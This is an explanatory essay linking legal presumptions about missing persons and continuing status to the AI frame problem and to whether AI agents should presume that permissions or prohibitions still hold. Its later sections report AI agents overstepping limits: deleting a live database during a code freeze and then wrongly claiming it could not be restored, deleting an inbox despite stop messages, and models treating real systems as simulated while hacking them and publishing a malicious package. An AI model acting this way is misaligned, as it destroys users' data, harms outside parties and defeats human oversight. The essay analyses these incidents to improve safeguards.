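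Who inherits a house can depend on the date of death. In the Supreme Court of Queensland's *Re Thomson* (2015), a couple owned a property jointly, so it would pass to whichever of them lived longer. The woman was last known to be alive in December 1999, and the man died in August 2006. The judge did not find enough evidence that she had died around the time she disappeared, or that her partner had killed her, and ordered that the property was part of her estate.

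Some legal systems fix a date of death. A Scottish statute quoted on BAILII, a database of British and Irish law, presumed that the missing person died on the day the seven years ended. The American court in *Clarke v. Canfield* read a similar date into its own statute and called the rule arbitrary. It thought the legislature had wanted a way to settle lawsuits even if the presumed date was wrong.

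### What happens when a witness disagrees?

The High Court of Australia's *Axon v Axon* (1937) concerned a woman whose first husband, Mauro Herzich, left her in 1923. She married Edwin Axon in 1932 and sued him for maintenance five years later. Axon replied that Herzich had still been alive in 1932, so her marriage to Axon was void. Axon's witness swore to having met Herzich in 1936, but another witness knew the same man by the name Herzog.

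The seven-year rule did not help her much. Chief Justice Latham pointed out that it could show only that Herzich was dead by the hearing in 1937, not by the wedding in 1932. Herzich owed her maintenance and so had good reason to hide from her, which made his silence weak evidence that he had died. Latham thought she had to prove that her second marriage was valid.

Justice Dixon agreed about the seven-year rule but relied on another presumption, that a properly celebrated marriage is valid. Axon therefore had to prove that Herzich was alive on the wedding day. Justice Evatt thought the bigamy law itself implied that an absent spouse had died before the remarriage. All three sent the case back for another hearing.

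Dixon quoted the American scholar James Bradley Thayer, who wrote in 1898 that the presumption of life is only a general supposition that things continue, which applies "to an orange as well as a man". Its purpose is to save people from having to prove again every minute that something still exists. This is close to Maimonides' argument from endless possibilities. Dixon added that the inference weakens with time, and that illness, war or other danger can defeat it.

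Thayer also argued that a presumption in court only obliges the other side to produce evidence. Once that side has produced enough for a court to find in its favor, the presumption no longer applies and the court decides on the evidence alone. Edmund Morgan, a later American scholar of evidence, thought a presumption should shift the burden of persuasion, so that the other side loses unless it convinces the court that the presumed fact is false.

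Suppose a court had presumed Herzich dead before the wedding. On Thayer's theory, the witness who claimed to have met him could end the presumption, and Mrs. Axon would have to persuade the court that he had died. On Morgan's theory, Mr. Axon would have to persuade the court that the man the witness met was Herzich. If the court could not decide, Mrs. Axon would lose under Thayer's theory and win under Morgan's.

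The case for Thayer's theory is that a presumption is not evidence, so it should carry no weight once both sides have given evidence. A court can still consider years of silence as an ordinary fact. The case for Morgan's theory is that some presumptions exist for a good reason, such as protecting marriages, and should not disappear because of testimony the court doubts. Dixon's approach resembles Morgan's theory, since he treated the marriage as valid unless the court was satisfied that Herzich had been alive.

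The presumption of prior status also resembles Morgan's theory in one respect. In Heller's view, the presumption still decides the case when two witnesses contradict two others, whereas a presumption of Thayer's kind would already have ceased to apply.

### England since 2013

The UK Parliament's *Presumption of Death Act 2013* lets people ask the High Court to declare a missing person dead. The court must do so if it is satisfied that the person has died, or if nobody has known the person to be alive for at least seven years. The Ministry of Justice's *Presumption of Death Act 2013 Explanatory Notes* point out that these are separate grounds, so a family with convincing evidence of death does not have to wait seven years.

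Unlike *Phené*, the Act requires the court to state a date. If the court is satisfied that the person died during some period but cannot tell when, it must choose the end of that period. If seven years' absence is the only ground, it must choose the end of the seven years. This is the date Knight wanted in 1837. It is no more likely to be correct than it was then, but property rights can depend on the date, and under the Act nobody has to prove when the person actually died.

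According to The Gazette's *What is the Presumption of Death Act 2013?*, the court can change or cancel a declaration of death if the missing person returns, and executors sometimes buy insurance in case that happens. When the court changes a declaration, it can also make orders about property that people acquired because of it. But canceling a declaration does not revive the marriage it ended, so a wife who has remarried can stay with her new husband.

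This is the main difference from Jewish law, where the first husband's return would show that his wife had been married to him all along. English law can set a deadline because it can limit the harm of a wrong declaration. A rabbinic court cannot limit that harm for a woman who has remarried or for her children, so it has much more reason to avoid a mistake. But its caution can also leave a widow unable to remarry for the rest of her life, which the relaxed rules of evidence are meant to prevent.

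As a result, neither system is always more lenient. Suppose a man leaves for work and nobody hears from him for eight years. An English court must declare him dead if his wife applies, while a rabbinic court would not usually free her to remarry on that basis alone. But if he has been gone for only a month and a traveler mentions in passing that he helped to bury him, a rabbinic court could let her remarry based on that remark, while an English judge might well want more evidence.

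## How do AI programs reason that facts persist?

Thayer's supposition that things continue is so ordinary that people rarely notice making it, but the researchers who first wrote programs to reason about the world had to, because their programs used only the assumptions they were given.

### The frame problem

John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described the difficulty in 1969. In one of their examples, a man looks up a friend's number in the phone book and dials it. A program should be able to prove that the two will then be talking. But its rules specified only that the man would know the number after looking it up, not that he would still have a telephone or that his friend would still be at home. The proof failed until McCarthy and Hayes added both facts by hand.

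They called this the frame problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives a simpler case. A program has two rules: painting an object gives it the new color, and moving an object puts it in the new place. Someone paints a red object blue and then moves it from the house to the garden. The program can prove that the object is in the garden but not that it is blue, because the rules leave open the possibility that moving it changed its color.

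The obvious remedy is to state that moving an object does not change its color and that painting it does not change its position. A program may need such a statement, called a frame axiom, for nearly every pairing of an action with a fact. With 100 actions and 1,000 facts, there are 100,000 pairings. If each action changes five facts, the programmer must write 500 statements about what changes and 99,500 about what doesn't. *Actions* (Brachman and Levesque, 2005) puts the total about twice as high, because the program needs separate statements that true facts stay true and that false ones stay false.

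### The law of inertia

McCarthy and Hayes suggested that a programmer might list only what an action changes and let the program presume that everything else stays the same. Under this default, which researchers call the law of inertia, a fact that is true at one moment stays true at the next unless something changes it.

Ordinary logic cannot express such a default, because it never lets new information remove a conclusion. A presumption has to give way to evidence, so if the program learns that someone put the object in a pot of paint, it should stop concluding that the object kept its color. Logicians therefore designed systems that let a program draw a conclusion because it has no evidence against it, and withdraw the conclusion if evidence turns up.

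The logician Raymond Reiter published one of these systems in 1980. Lifschitz, in *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default*, explains how Reiter's default later became a single rule in answer set programming, a method in which a programmer writes rules and a solver works out which sets of conclusions they support. In his example, Alice is in a room, Bob is outside, and Bob comes in. The rule for staying in the room is:

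In₁(x) ← In₀(x), not ¬In₁(x)

The arrow means "if", and 0 and 1 stand for the moments before and after Bob enters. The symbol ¬ means that a statement is false, while "not" means only that the program cannot derive it. Under this rule, a person is in the room afterward if they were there before and the program cannot show that they are no longer there. The program therefore derives that Alice is still in the room, but the rule stops applying to her if the programmer adds that she is no longer there.

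A matching rule keeps people outside if they were outside before. Bob was outside, but he entered, and another rule puts anyone who enters in the room, so the presumption that he is still outside no longer holds. As with chazaka, the program needs a last known state and no proof of change, but it doesn't need evidence that the state continued.

The rule has worked in practical software as well as in examples. *Logic Programming Solution to the Frame Problem* (Lifschitz, 2012) quotes a nearly identical rule from the RCS/USA Advisor, a 2001 program by Texas Tech University and United Space Alliance. That rule keeps the signal on a wire at its last value unless the program can show that the value no longer holds.

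McCarthy and Hayes also argued for defaults on the grounds that however many exceptions a programmer lists, it is always possible to think of more. Looking up a number and dialing it normally leads to a conversation, but the page might be torn out of the phone book, someone might have inked over the number, or the phone system might be down. Maimonides defended chazaka with much the same argument. The argument shows that people and programs need some default, but it doesn't show that presuming facts persist is usually right.

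The usual reason for assuming that facts persist is that most things stay the same when something happens. The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that this depends on which properties one counts. He defined a "fridgeon" as any particle that exists while his fridge is switched on. Switching off the fridge then changes every particle in the universe. A programmer would leave fridgeons out, but Fodor's point was that the law of inertia does not justify doing so.

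Legal statuses can change in a similar way. If a man dies overseas, his wife becomes a widow although nothing has happened to her. This is some reason to trust a presumption about a legal status less than one about a physical condition, and several later jurists did trust it less.

### The gun that unloads itself

McCarthy later proposed that a program should assume as few exceptions to inertia as possible. Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, showed that this fails in a very simple story, now known as the Yale shooting problem after their university. A man is alive. Someone loads a gun, waits for a while and then shoots him. The program knows that loading makes the gun loaded and that a shot from a loaded gun kills. It has no rule that waiting changes anything. It should conclude that the man dies, but two stories fit its instructions:

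| After this step | Expected story | Unwanted story |
|---|---|---|
| Load | Man alive, gun loaded | Man alive, gun loaded |
| Wait | Man alive, gun loaded | Man alive, gun unloaded |
| Shoot | Man dead | Man alive |

Apart from the loading, which both stories share, each story contains one exception to inertia. In the first, the shot kills the man. In the second, the gun becomes unloaded during the wait, and the shot is harmless. At least one such exception is unavoidable, because the man dies if the gun stays loaded. Minimizing exceptions therefore permits both stories, and the program cannot determine whether the man dies.

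The second story seems absurd because nothing caused the gun to unload. But a program that only minimizes exceptions does not check for causes, so it can accept the unloading to avoid a different exception, the man's death.

Hanks and McDermott noticed that a program reaches the expected conclusion if it works forward in time, first presuming that the gun stays loaded through the wait and then working out what the shot does. If it works backward, it first presumes that the man survives the shot and then infers that the gun must have been unloaded. They concluded that the program should work forward, which makes exceptions happen as late as possible. They added that even this would be wrong if several years passed before the shot, because it would then be reasonable to assume that the gun was no longer loaded.

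The man who immerses in an unmeasured bath raises the same problem, since presuming that he is still impure would mean inferring that the bath had too little water. Avraham and Shkop avoided this by first settling whether the bath had enough.

Answer set programming avoids the unwanted story in a similar way, because its rules run in only one direction. The program can derive the man's death from a loaded gun and a shot, but it cannot derive an unloaded gun from his survival. Nothing else supports the claim that the gun was unloaded, so the inertia rule keeps it loaded. Lifschitz points out that Hanks and McDermott had tested only a close variant of Reiter's default, but their result still made researchers distrust the original for years.

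### Reiter's solution

In 1991 Reiter published a solution that uses ordinary logic and needs no defaults. It gives each fact F a single statement that covers every action. In a slightly simplified version of Brachman and Levesque's notation, the statement is:

F(do(a, s)) ≡ P(a, s) ∨ (F(s) ∧ ¬N(a, s))

Here do(a, s) is the situation that results from doing action a in situation s. P(a, s) means that the action makes F true, and N(a, s) means that it makes F false. So F holds after an action exactly when the action makes it true, or F held before and the action does not make it false.

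In the shooting story, the gun is loaded after an action if the action was loading it, or if it was already loaded and the action was not unloading it. Waiting neither loads nor unloads the gun, so it stays loaded. The man is alive after an action if he was alive before and the action was not shooting him with a loaded gun. He therefore dies, which rules out the unwanted story.

The solution is also much shorter than a full set of frame axioms. With 100 actions and 1,000 facts, the programmer needs 1,000 statements of this kind, 100 more to specify when each action is possible, and some to specify that actions with different names are different. The statements stay short as long as few actions affect each fact. If each action changes five facts, the 1,000 statements together include only 500 changes.

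This approach requires the programmer to assume that the list of causes is complete, meaning that no fact changes for a reason not on it. That assumption is reasonable in a puzzle but often false in a building full of people. De Giacomo and Levesque's *Progression and Regression Using Sensors* gives the example of a robot that opens a door. If the robot is alone in the building, it can conclude that the door will stay open until the robot closes it. If people are around, they may open and close doors at any time, so the robot has to check whether the door is still open.

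De Giacomo and Levesque therefore attach a condition to each statement about persistence. The robot relies on the last known state when the condition holds and on its sensors when they can settle the matter. The condition can differ for a fact and its opposite. For instance, a warning light may come on at any time but then stays on until the robot turns it off. The robot can presume that a light it saw on is still on, but not that one it saw off is still off. Ran made a similar adjustment for baths known to run short of water at times.

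A failed presumption can also be informative. If a security robot closes a door and later finds it open, it can infer that it is not alone.

Programmers can also overlook indirect effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a robot that takes a teacup with a spoon in it out of a cupboard. If the robot updates only the cup's location, it will conclude by the law of inertia that the spoon is still in the cupboard. Logicians have workable ways to handle such effects in a limited domain, and according to the encyclopedia the technical frame problem is more or less solved. Some philosophers still doubt that a robot with a huge number of beliefs could ever know that it had revised all the right ones.

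### The stolen car

Hanks and McDermott's preference for late changes works for the gun, but it can give the wrong date for a change that nobody saw. Kautz's *The Logic of Persistence* (1986) turned the preference into a formal rule. If two stories are the same up to some moment and one then has more changes, the rule prefers the other, so facts last as long as they can. This solves the shooting problem. The gun's unloading would come before the man's death, so the rule prefers the story in which the gun stays loaded.

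Kautz ended the paper with an objection to his own rule. In his example, he parks his car in the morning, presumes from his office that it is still there, and later learns that it is gone. A program that follows the rule concludes that the car stayed in the lot until the last possible moment before he found out. Kautz called this clearly unreasonable, because someone could have stolen the car five minutes after he left it.

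Suppose Kautz parked at 9 a.m., found the space empty at 5 p.m., and had no reason to think the theft more likely at one time than another. The chance that the thief came in the last five minutes is 5 in 480, or about 1 percent. If Kautz trusted the rule, he would ask the parking attendant only about the moments just before 5 p.m., though the thief had probably left hours earlier.

Kautz explained that the rule often works because causes come before their effects. A program that settles earlier facts first usually settles the causes first, as with the loaded gun and the death. But the car's presence at noon is no reason to place the theft at 4:59. Kautz concluded that programs would need a richer theory of causation.

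Reiter's solution does not show when the theft happened either. If the programmer has listed no action that removes the car, the program proves that the car is still there, and the empty space contradicts it. If theft is on the list, the program can infer that a theft occurred at some point, but it cannot determine when without more information. English judges took roughly the same position on missing people in *Phené*.

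For the ritual bath that ran short, the Sages chose the earliest possible date for the change, whereas Kautz's rule puts a change as late as possible. The two are equally poor as estimates, because each picks one end of the period. But the Sages had a legal reason to choose the strict end, because the bathers had been impure beforehand. A program used to work out where a car went has no such reason to choose either end.

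### Confidence that decays

*Persistence and Probabilistic Projection* (Dean and Kanazawa, 1989) illustrates another weakness of the law of inertia with a newspaper left on a train. A commuter can easily predict that the newspaper will be gone the next time he takes that train, even though he is unlikely to know who will remove it or when. But a program that follows the law of inertia infers that the newspaper is still there unless it can predict a particular event that removes it.

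Dean and Kanazawa replaced the single default with a separate rule for each kind of fact, which gives the probability that the fact is still true after a certain time. In the simplest version, the probability is e^(−λt), where t is the time since the fact was known to be true and λ sets how fast it falls. In their example, a robot foreman has to decide which truck to load next, and the probability that a truck is still waiting at the dock falls by 5 percent every 15 minutes.

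After one hour, which is four periods of 15 minutes, the probability that the truck is still waiting is 0.95⁴, or about 81 percent. It falls to one half after about 13.5 periods, so the fact "the truck is waiting" has a half-life of about 203 minutes. After eight hours the probability is about 19 percent, whereas under the law of inertia it would still be 100 percent.

The method also works when nobody knows exactly when the fact became true. Suppose the truck was equally likely to have arrived at 1 p.m. or at 2 p.m. At 3 p.m., the chance that it is still there is 66 percent if it came at 1 and 81 percent if it came at 2, so the overall chance is about 74 percent. Dean and Kanazawa do the same calculation with an integral over all possible arrival times.

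McCarthy and Hayes had objected in 1969 that the information needed to assign such probabilities is usually unavailable. Dean and Kanazawa answered that a program can collect it by checking from time to time whether a fact is still true and recording how long it lasted. For example, if five trucks waited 20, 40, 60, 90 and 240 minutes, the program would put the probability that a truck is still there after 70 minutes at 40 percent, because two of the five were. This works for trucks, which arrive every day, but not for events that a program has recorded once or never.

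A constant decay rate is also a simplification, because it implies that a driver who has waited three hours is no more likely to leave in the next 15 minutes than one who has just arrived. Dean and Kanazawa note that an announcement that the factory is about to close will send many drivers away at once, while an offer of free coffee and donuts may keep them longer. They warn that a program can count the same departures twice if the general decay rate already includes drivers who left at closing time and the program lowers the probability again for the announcement. It would be a mistake in the same way to count the dough's earlier purity twice.

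Decay gives a sensible answer about the stolen car. If the chance of a theft is small and constant, the car is about equally likely to have been stolen at any minute of the day. Decay also fits Hanks and McDermott's remark about the gun left for years, and Justice Dixon's view that the inference that a missing person is alive weakens with time. But the robot foreman still has to decide how low the probability may fall before it sends someone to check the dock.

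### Language models and changing facts

Modern language models, which are trained on very large amounts of text to generate more of it, usually have neither a law of inertia nor a list of facts to apply it to. They work from the text they are given and what they absorbed in training. *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes from three kinds of experiment that the models do not reliably maintain a fact that the text does not state. With no committed choice to draw on, they gave the answers people most commonly give. Writing each step down helps, but the paper regards this as a workaround because the information is then kept in the text.

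*ProRAC* (2025) presents a method for reasoning about actions one step at a time. It found that after an action, models sometimes changed the state of unrelated objects and sometimes failed to change the state of objects the action affected. The paper connects these errors with the frame problem. Models also missed indirect effects, such as the spoon that moves with the cup.

A model's training data ends on some date, so without newer information the model will answer as if nothing has changed since. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) uses 3,511 questions about 1,334 entities to separate two kinds of wrong answer about who holds a position: stale recall, where the model names someone who held it when the training data was collected, and confabulation, where the model names someone who never held it. A stale answer could be a correct statement about the past if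 the model gave a date.

AI models can give outdated answers even when they have some access to newer information. *Time Present and Time Past* (2026) reviews several tests, including evolveQA, which other researchers built in 2025 from date-stamped reports by the cloud services AWS and Azure and the World Health Organization. Accuracy dropped by 6 to 31 percent on facts that had changed. Models often gave an outdated answer to an open question but picked the current answer from a list of choices, so they evidently had some access to the new fact, and missing information cannot fully explain the errors. In OAKS, a 2026 test in which facts arrive in a stream, models failed to keep track of which facts had replaced earlier ones.

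The problem affects AI agents in practice, which act for a user and may store notes about that user between conversations. *The Memory Trust Gap* (2026) gives the example of an agent that remembers a user's usual airline. If the user has since switched, the agent may book the old airline even when the right answer is in the current conversation. The law of inertia would not justify this mistake, since the agent has evidence of the change.

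Often the proof that a status has changed is only implied. Suppose a user's stored notes say that she cycles to work, and she later mentions that she has broken her leg. A good assistant would infer that she has stopped cycling. *STALE* (2026) tests models on 400 conflicts between old notes and newer information, with three questions about each. It found that models could recognize that a note was outdated and still fail to act on the new information. They were also easily misled by questions that assumed the old fact was still true, which in this example might be a question about which cycle route to take tomorrow. Conflicts in which one change makes several other notes outdated were especially hard.

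*STALE* also tested a remedy called CUPMEM. When the agent stores new information, CUPMEM decides what that information invalidates, instead of waiting for a question. This improved results substantially. It would plausibly help with misleading questions, because the agent has already worked out the user's current situation before anyone asks about a cycle route.

*PACMI* (2026) explains that searching the notes more carefully is not enough, because an outdated note can be exactly on the subject of a question and the search will still find it. Deleting outdated notes isn't a good solution either, since a user may ask about the past. *PACMI* therefore keeps them as history and records which notes depend on which others, so that a change to one note can invalidate all the notes that depend on it. However, the benchmark used in its test supplied these dependencies in advance, so the test doesn't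 show whether an agent could identify them by itself.

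## Should an AI agent presume that a permission or instruction still holds?

An agent can do more harm by being wrong about what it is allowed to do than by booking the wrong airline because of an outdated note. A mistake about permission can lead it to delete a company's records or break into a stranger's computer, and AI agents did both in 2025 and 2026.

### The database and the inbox

In July 2025 the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing an AI coding agent from Replit. The project was under a "code and action freeze", meant to prevent any change to live systems. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database anyway, erasing data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. It then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he recovered it.

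The agent acted as though it could still make changes freely, as a coding agent normally can. But the freeze was the last known status, and nobody had lifted it. The agent later generated an explanation that it had panicked and broken an instruction to wait for human approval. This is weak evidence of the cause, since the agent had also been wrong about restoring the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones, which protects live data even if an agent ignores a freeze.

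In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, connected her email to OpenClaw, an agent that ran on her computer. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she said so. Goldman (2026) reports in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* that the agent deleted her inbox, and that she had to run to the computer to stop it.

Yue explained what happened in a post that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his weblog. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which a program shortens the earlier part of a long conversation so that the model can keep working. Compaction removed her instruction to wait, and the agent then behaved as though she had never restricted it.

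The lost instruction may explain why the agent started deleting, but not why it kept running commands after Yue told it to stop. She sent three messages within three minutes, and any one of them should have ended whatever permission the agent was acting on. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* adds that Yue had already removed all the instructions to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files, but thought she might have missed one.

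Yue, too, had presumed that the instruction would work on the real inbox, because it had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. But the test inbox showed only how the agent behaved when nothing pushed the instruction out of its memory. Similarly, Rav Pappa would not assume that an ox that gored other oxen would also gore other species.

### Models that thought they were in a simulation

In September 2026, Anthropic described four more serious incidents in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. All four happened during exercises in which a model had to break into a target machine and retrieve a secret. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. None of the prompts specified which systems the models could attack.

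The model Claude Mythos 5 was right at first to treat its surroundings as simulated. It then found credentials that let it reach the real internet, but it kept describing what it encountered there as part of the simulation. It uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository where programmers get most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package. One of them leaked its credentials, which the model used to enter a security company's live database.

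This is a presumption of prior status that should have given way to evidence. Anthropic showed other copies of Mythos 5 each result the original had received, one at a time and without the earlier conversation. The copies judged 79 percent of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the original had clearly described the evidence that way in about 1 percent of its actions.

The belief also did not fully explain what the model did. Anthropic replayed the moment before Mythos 5 committed to uploading the package and added evidence that the target was real. The share of replays in which the model acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11 percent to 88 percent, but it attacked about as often as before. It abandoned the upload to the real repository only when its results included an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet. Even then,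 it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22 percent of replays.

An unnamed research model at Anthropic made more effort to find out. Its target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours, and the model reached the internet while searching for it. The model ran tests, wrongly concluded that it was inside a complete replica of the internet, and broke into neighboring systems. It stopped when it recognized a real company's name. Stopping was partly luck, because the model did so in only 5.5 percent of replays from that point.

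Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake when it attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. Its reasoning described the website and users as real, but it assumed that a company it could reach from the exercise must be part of the exercise. Presuming that an earlier permission still held could not have justified the attack, because nobody had ever given it permission to attack that company. An agent has to establish what a permission covered before considering whether it has lapsed.

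### Developers' rules on approval

Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, a later instruction replaces an earlier one of the same authority if it contradicts the earlier one, overrides it or makes it irrelevant. When it is hard to tell whether a user has changed the subject, the model should lean toward assuming that the earlier context still matters, while considering common-sense cues such as the time between messages.

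This is close to a presumption that a prior status continues, with the presumption weakening over time. It applies to permissions and prohibitions alike, so it does not favor caution by itself. The caution comes from other rules, under which a model should take extra care with actions that are hard to reverse, such as deleting a file, and ask when a choice depends on what the user meant.

The same document ranks instructions by who gave them. OpenAI's own rules come first, then those of the developer who built the application, then the user's. Text that a model reads on a website or receives from another program has no authority unless one of these three gives it some. A user can therefore cancel her own ban on deleting files but not the developer's, and a web page cannot cancel either.

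All these rules depend on the model still being able to see the instruction. But OpenAI explains that ChatGPT shortens long conversations, prioritizing the newest and most relevant parts, and that the user may not know which parts the model can see. Someone who gave an instruction in the morning may still be relying on it in the afternoon, when the model can no longer see it.

This version dates from October 2025, and OpenAI has since revised the document. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents five values as the basis of the version of October 29, 2026, including faithfulness to human intent. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new subsection on how conversations, stored memories and other context should inform a model's understanding of what people want. This matters for old permissions because a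 memory of what a user once allowed is evidence, but not proof, of what she wants now. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and in practice.

*Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) describes Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, a 37-page document meant to keep humans in meaningful control of very advanced AI and to guide the development of Microsoft's models from 2027. *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, September 2026) reports that a model must fail a task rather than work around the rules. Under such a rule, a model that cannot finish a task without breaking a restriction has no reason to look for signs that the restriction has lapsed.

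Agent products often handle these questions through settings, which may let a user approve an action once, for the rest of a session, or permanently. Microsoft's *Application card* for Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends emails and manages files, explains that the agent needs the user's explicit approval before each sensitive action. An agent with permanent approval has to presume much more about what the user still wants than an agent with approval for a single action, because the user may have forgotten giving permanent approval by the time the agent relies on it.

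### Expiry, revocation and the gap before use

Computer systems have long dealt with permissions that may go out of date. When a user connects an agent to her email, the email service usually gives the agent an access token, a string of characters that the agent sends with each request. The token has a scope, such as reading messages but not deleting them, and it expires, often after about an hour. The agent may also hold a refresh token, which lets it get new access tokens until the user withdraws her consent.

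An expiry date reverses the presumption that a permission still holds. The permission ends at a known time unless somebody renews it, so ending it doesn't depend on anyone noticing that circumstances have changed.

Withdrawing consent early, known as revocation, is less dependable. If the email service looks up each token in its own records, revocation works immediately. But some services check only the token's signature and expiry time. If such a service issues a one-hour token at 2:00 and the user revokes it at 2:10, the token still works for another 50 minutes. A shorter token life narrows this gap but requires more frequent renewals.

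A valid token shows only that the service will accept a request. OpenClaw was evidently able to delete Yue's email, although she had told it to wait. Opus 4.7 treated being able to reach a website as a sign that it was allowed to attack the site.

Even a correct check can be out of date by the time a program acts on it. Programmers call this the gap between time of check and time of use. For example, a program may confirm that a user is allowed to change a file, then open the file a moment later. If an attacker swaps in a different file between those steps, the program changes that one instead. The usual remedy is to combine the check and the action into one step, so that nothing can happen between them.

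The gap can be much longer for an agent. Suppose a user looks through a folder at 9 a.m. and approves deleting everything in it. At noon a colleague adds a contract to the folder, and at 3 p.m. the agent deletes it all. The approval never lapsed, but the user gave it before the contract was in the folder. The agent could avoid this by recording which files she approved and deleting only those. The rabbis limited a human agent's authority in a similar way. They held that a man who sends an agent to betroth a wife for him does not authorize a match with a woman who was married when he sent the agent.

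### How long do agents follow an instruction?

Anthropic tested whether a reminder would stop Mythos 5 from continuing its attack. Researchers chose points in the transcript shortly before the model did something harmful and inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. They varied how many turns the model took between the reminder and the harmful action.

| Turns between the reminder and the action | Replays in which the model stopped |
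|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Most of the decline came after a single turn. The reminder was still in the conversation, unlike Yue's instruction, which OpenClaw had lost. Anthropic suspects that the model's recent actions make it likely to continue in the same direction. Anthropic saw the same pattern in the Opus 4.7 and research model incidents.

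The test shows that a prohibition can lose much of its effect almost immediately, even while it is still visible to the model. It does not show how often agents forget instructions in ordinary work, for two reasons. The researchers started from a transcript in which the model was already pursuing a harmful plan, and the longest delay was only three turns, in an incident that lasted almost 1,900 actions.

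Opus 4.7 responded better to reminders about permission. In replays from the point where it discovered the real company, it interacted with the company's site about 69 percent of the time. Adding a registration record that showed the business was several years old made almost no difference, because the model had already identified the company as real. A banner on the company's system prohibiting access lowered the rate to about 23 percent, and in nearly all of those cases the model only read material and changed nothing. A note from the operator that access was prohibited lowered the rate to zero.

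Unprompted, the model considered who owned the site or whether it had authorization in only 1.5 percent of replays. When asked directly whether it was authorized, it answered yes 75 percent of the time. But when researchers then asked who had granted the authorization and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model acknowledged every time that the authorization did not cover such a system. An agent could check both points before acting, with almost no extra work.

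Compaction can also make an agent either less or more cautious. For OpenClaw it removed a restriction. In the Mythos 5 transcript, researchers paused the model at many points and asked whether its actions might affect real systems. Early in the incident its answer was often yes, but between the first and second compactions it almost never was. Immediately after the second, the answer was yes about 40 percent of the time. Shortening the conversation may have removed some of the context that had supported the model's belief that it was in a simulation.

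Shyamal Anadkat, a former OpenAI engineer, told Goldman that a system that gets 95 percent of its steps right becomes chaotic over 20 steps. If each step carried an independent 5 percent chance of breaking a standing instruction, the chance of completing all 20 without a breach would be 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent. The steps are probably not independent, and if momentum affects the system, one breach makes another more likely.

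In a simulated version of these exercises, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Even 30 percent is too often to rely on a model's memory of a prohibition when a technical barrier is available. Replit could withdraw an agent's ability to change live data whenever a customer declares a freeze, so that the freeze would hold even if the agent forgot it.

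### The grant and the earlier prohibition

Suppose that in May a user gives an agent permission to delete old files, and in July the agent wants to rely on that permission. The agent could presume that the permission still holds. But it had no permission before May, and one could instead presume that this earlier status continues.

The rule of prior status favors the permission, because the permission is the last known status. Shkop's argument about the order of questions leads to the same result. Whether the agent may delete the files depends on whether the permission still stands, so presuming that it does also resolves the doubt about deletion.

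In the case of the ritual bath, the bathers' earlier impurity counted against them only once someone had found the bath short of water. Similarly, the agent could rely on the May permission until something cast doubt on it, such as the user changing jobs or complaining about missing files. After that, it would go back to presuming it had no permission.

This works well for permissions but badly for prohibitions. Before the freeze on Lemkin's project, the agent could presumably make changes. Suppose it later saw a sign that the freeze might be over, such as a message that the new version had gone live. By the reasoning applied to the bath, the sign would weaken the presumption that the freeze still held, and the agent's earlier freedom would count in favor of acting. The agent would then resume work on the live database without confirming that the freeze had ended.

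So the reason to treat permissions and prohibitions differently has to come from the consequences of mistakes. An agent that wrongly presumes a prohibition still holds usually causes a delay, which someone can end by lifting the prohibition, but one that acts on an expired permission may destroy something irreplaceable. This is a good reason to let permissions lapse sooner than prohibitions, at least for actions that are hard to reverse.

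Presuming that a prohibition still holds can sometimes cause harm. Suppose a company tells an agent in March not to pay a supplier because of a dispute, and the dispute ends in June. If the agent still refuses to pay in July, the company may owe a penalty. An agent told not to touch a server's settings might leave it overheating all night. In such cases the agent needs a way to reach somebody. The person who sets a prohibition can also prevent the problem by giving it an end date or naming an exception.

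### Who has to show that something changed?

If prohibitions should last longer, an agent that wants to act despite one should have to show that the prohibition has ended. The agent is like a claimant in a Jewish court, who has to justify taking something from another person.

One reason for this is that the agent is a poor judge when it has a stake in the answer. Mythos 5 interpreted signs that its environment was real as details of a simulation when believing this let it finish its task. Another reason is that the person who set the prohibition may not know that the agent considers it over, and so can't object. The agent should be able to rely on a clear message from someone with authority to lift the prohibition, but not on its own inference that the prohibition no longer serves a purpose.

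Ending a permission should require much less. The user doesn't need to explain why she changed her mind, and the agent should obey a message like Yue's "Stop don't do anything" at once, even if it thinks she has misunderstood. If the action is consequential, the agent should also pause and ask when it sees an ambiguous sign that the permission has ended.

This rule gives outsiders a way to interfere. If any sign of withdrawal stops an agent, a website owner could stop visiting agents by posting a notice that their users have revoked permission. OpenAI's ranking helps because it gives text on a website no authority to instruct the agent, but that text may still be evidence. The banner that deterred Opus 4.7 came from the company the model was attacking, which had no power to direct the model but knew whom it had allowed into its systems. A stranger's notice about what the user wants is much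 weaker evidence, and the agent can check it by asking the user.

An agent also needs an acceptable way to stop. Anthropic replayed the research model's incident, this time telling it that it could end the task without penalty if it gave a valid reason. Once the model discovered that its target had disappeared, it gave up within four turns in every replay. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its exercise eight times, but a configuration error kept the command from working, and it went on to break into an outsider's machine.

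### When is a question worth its cost?

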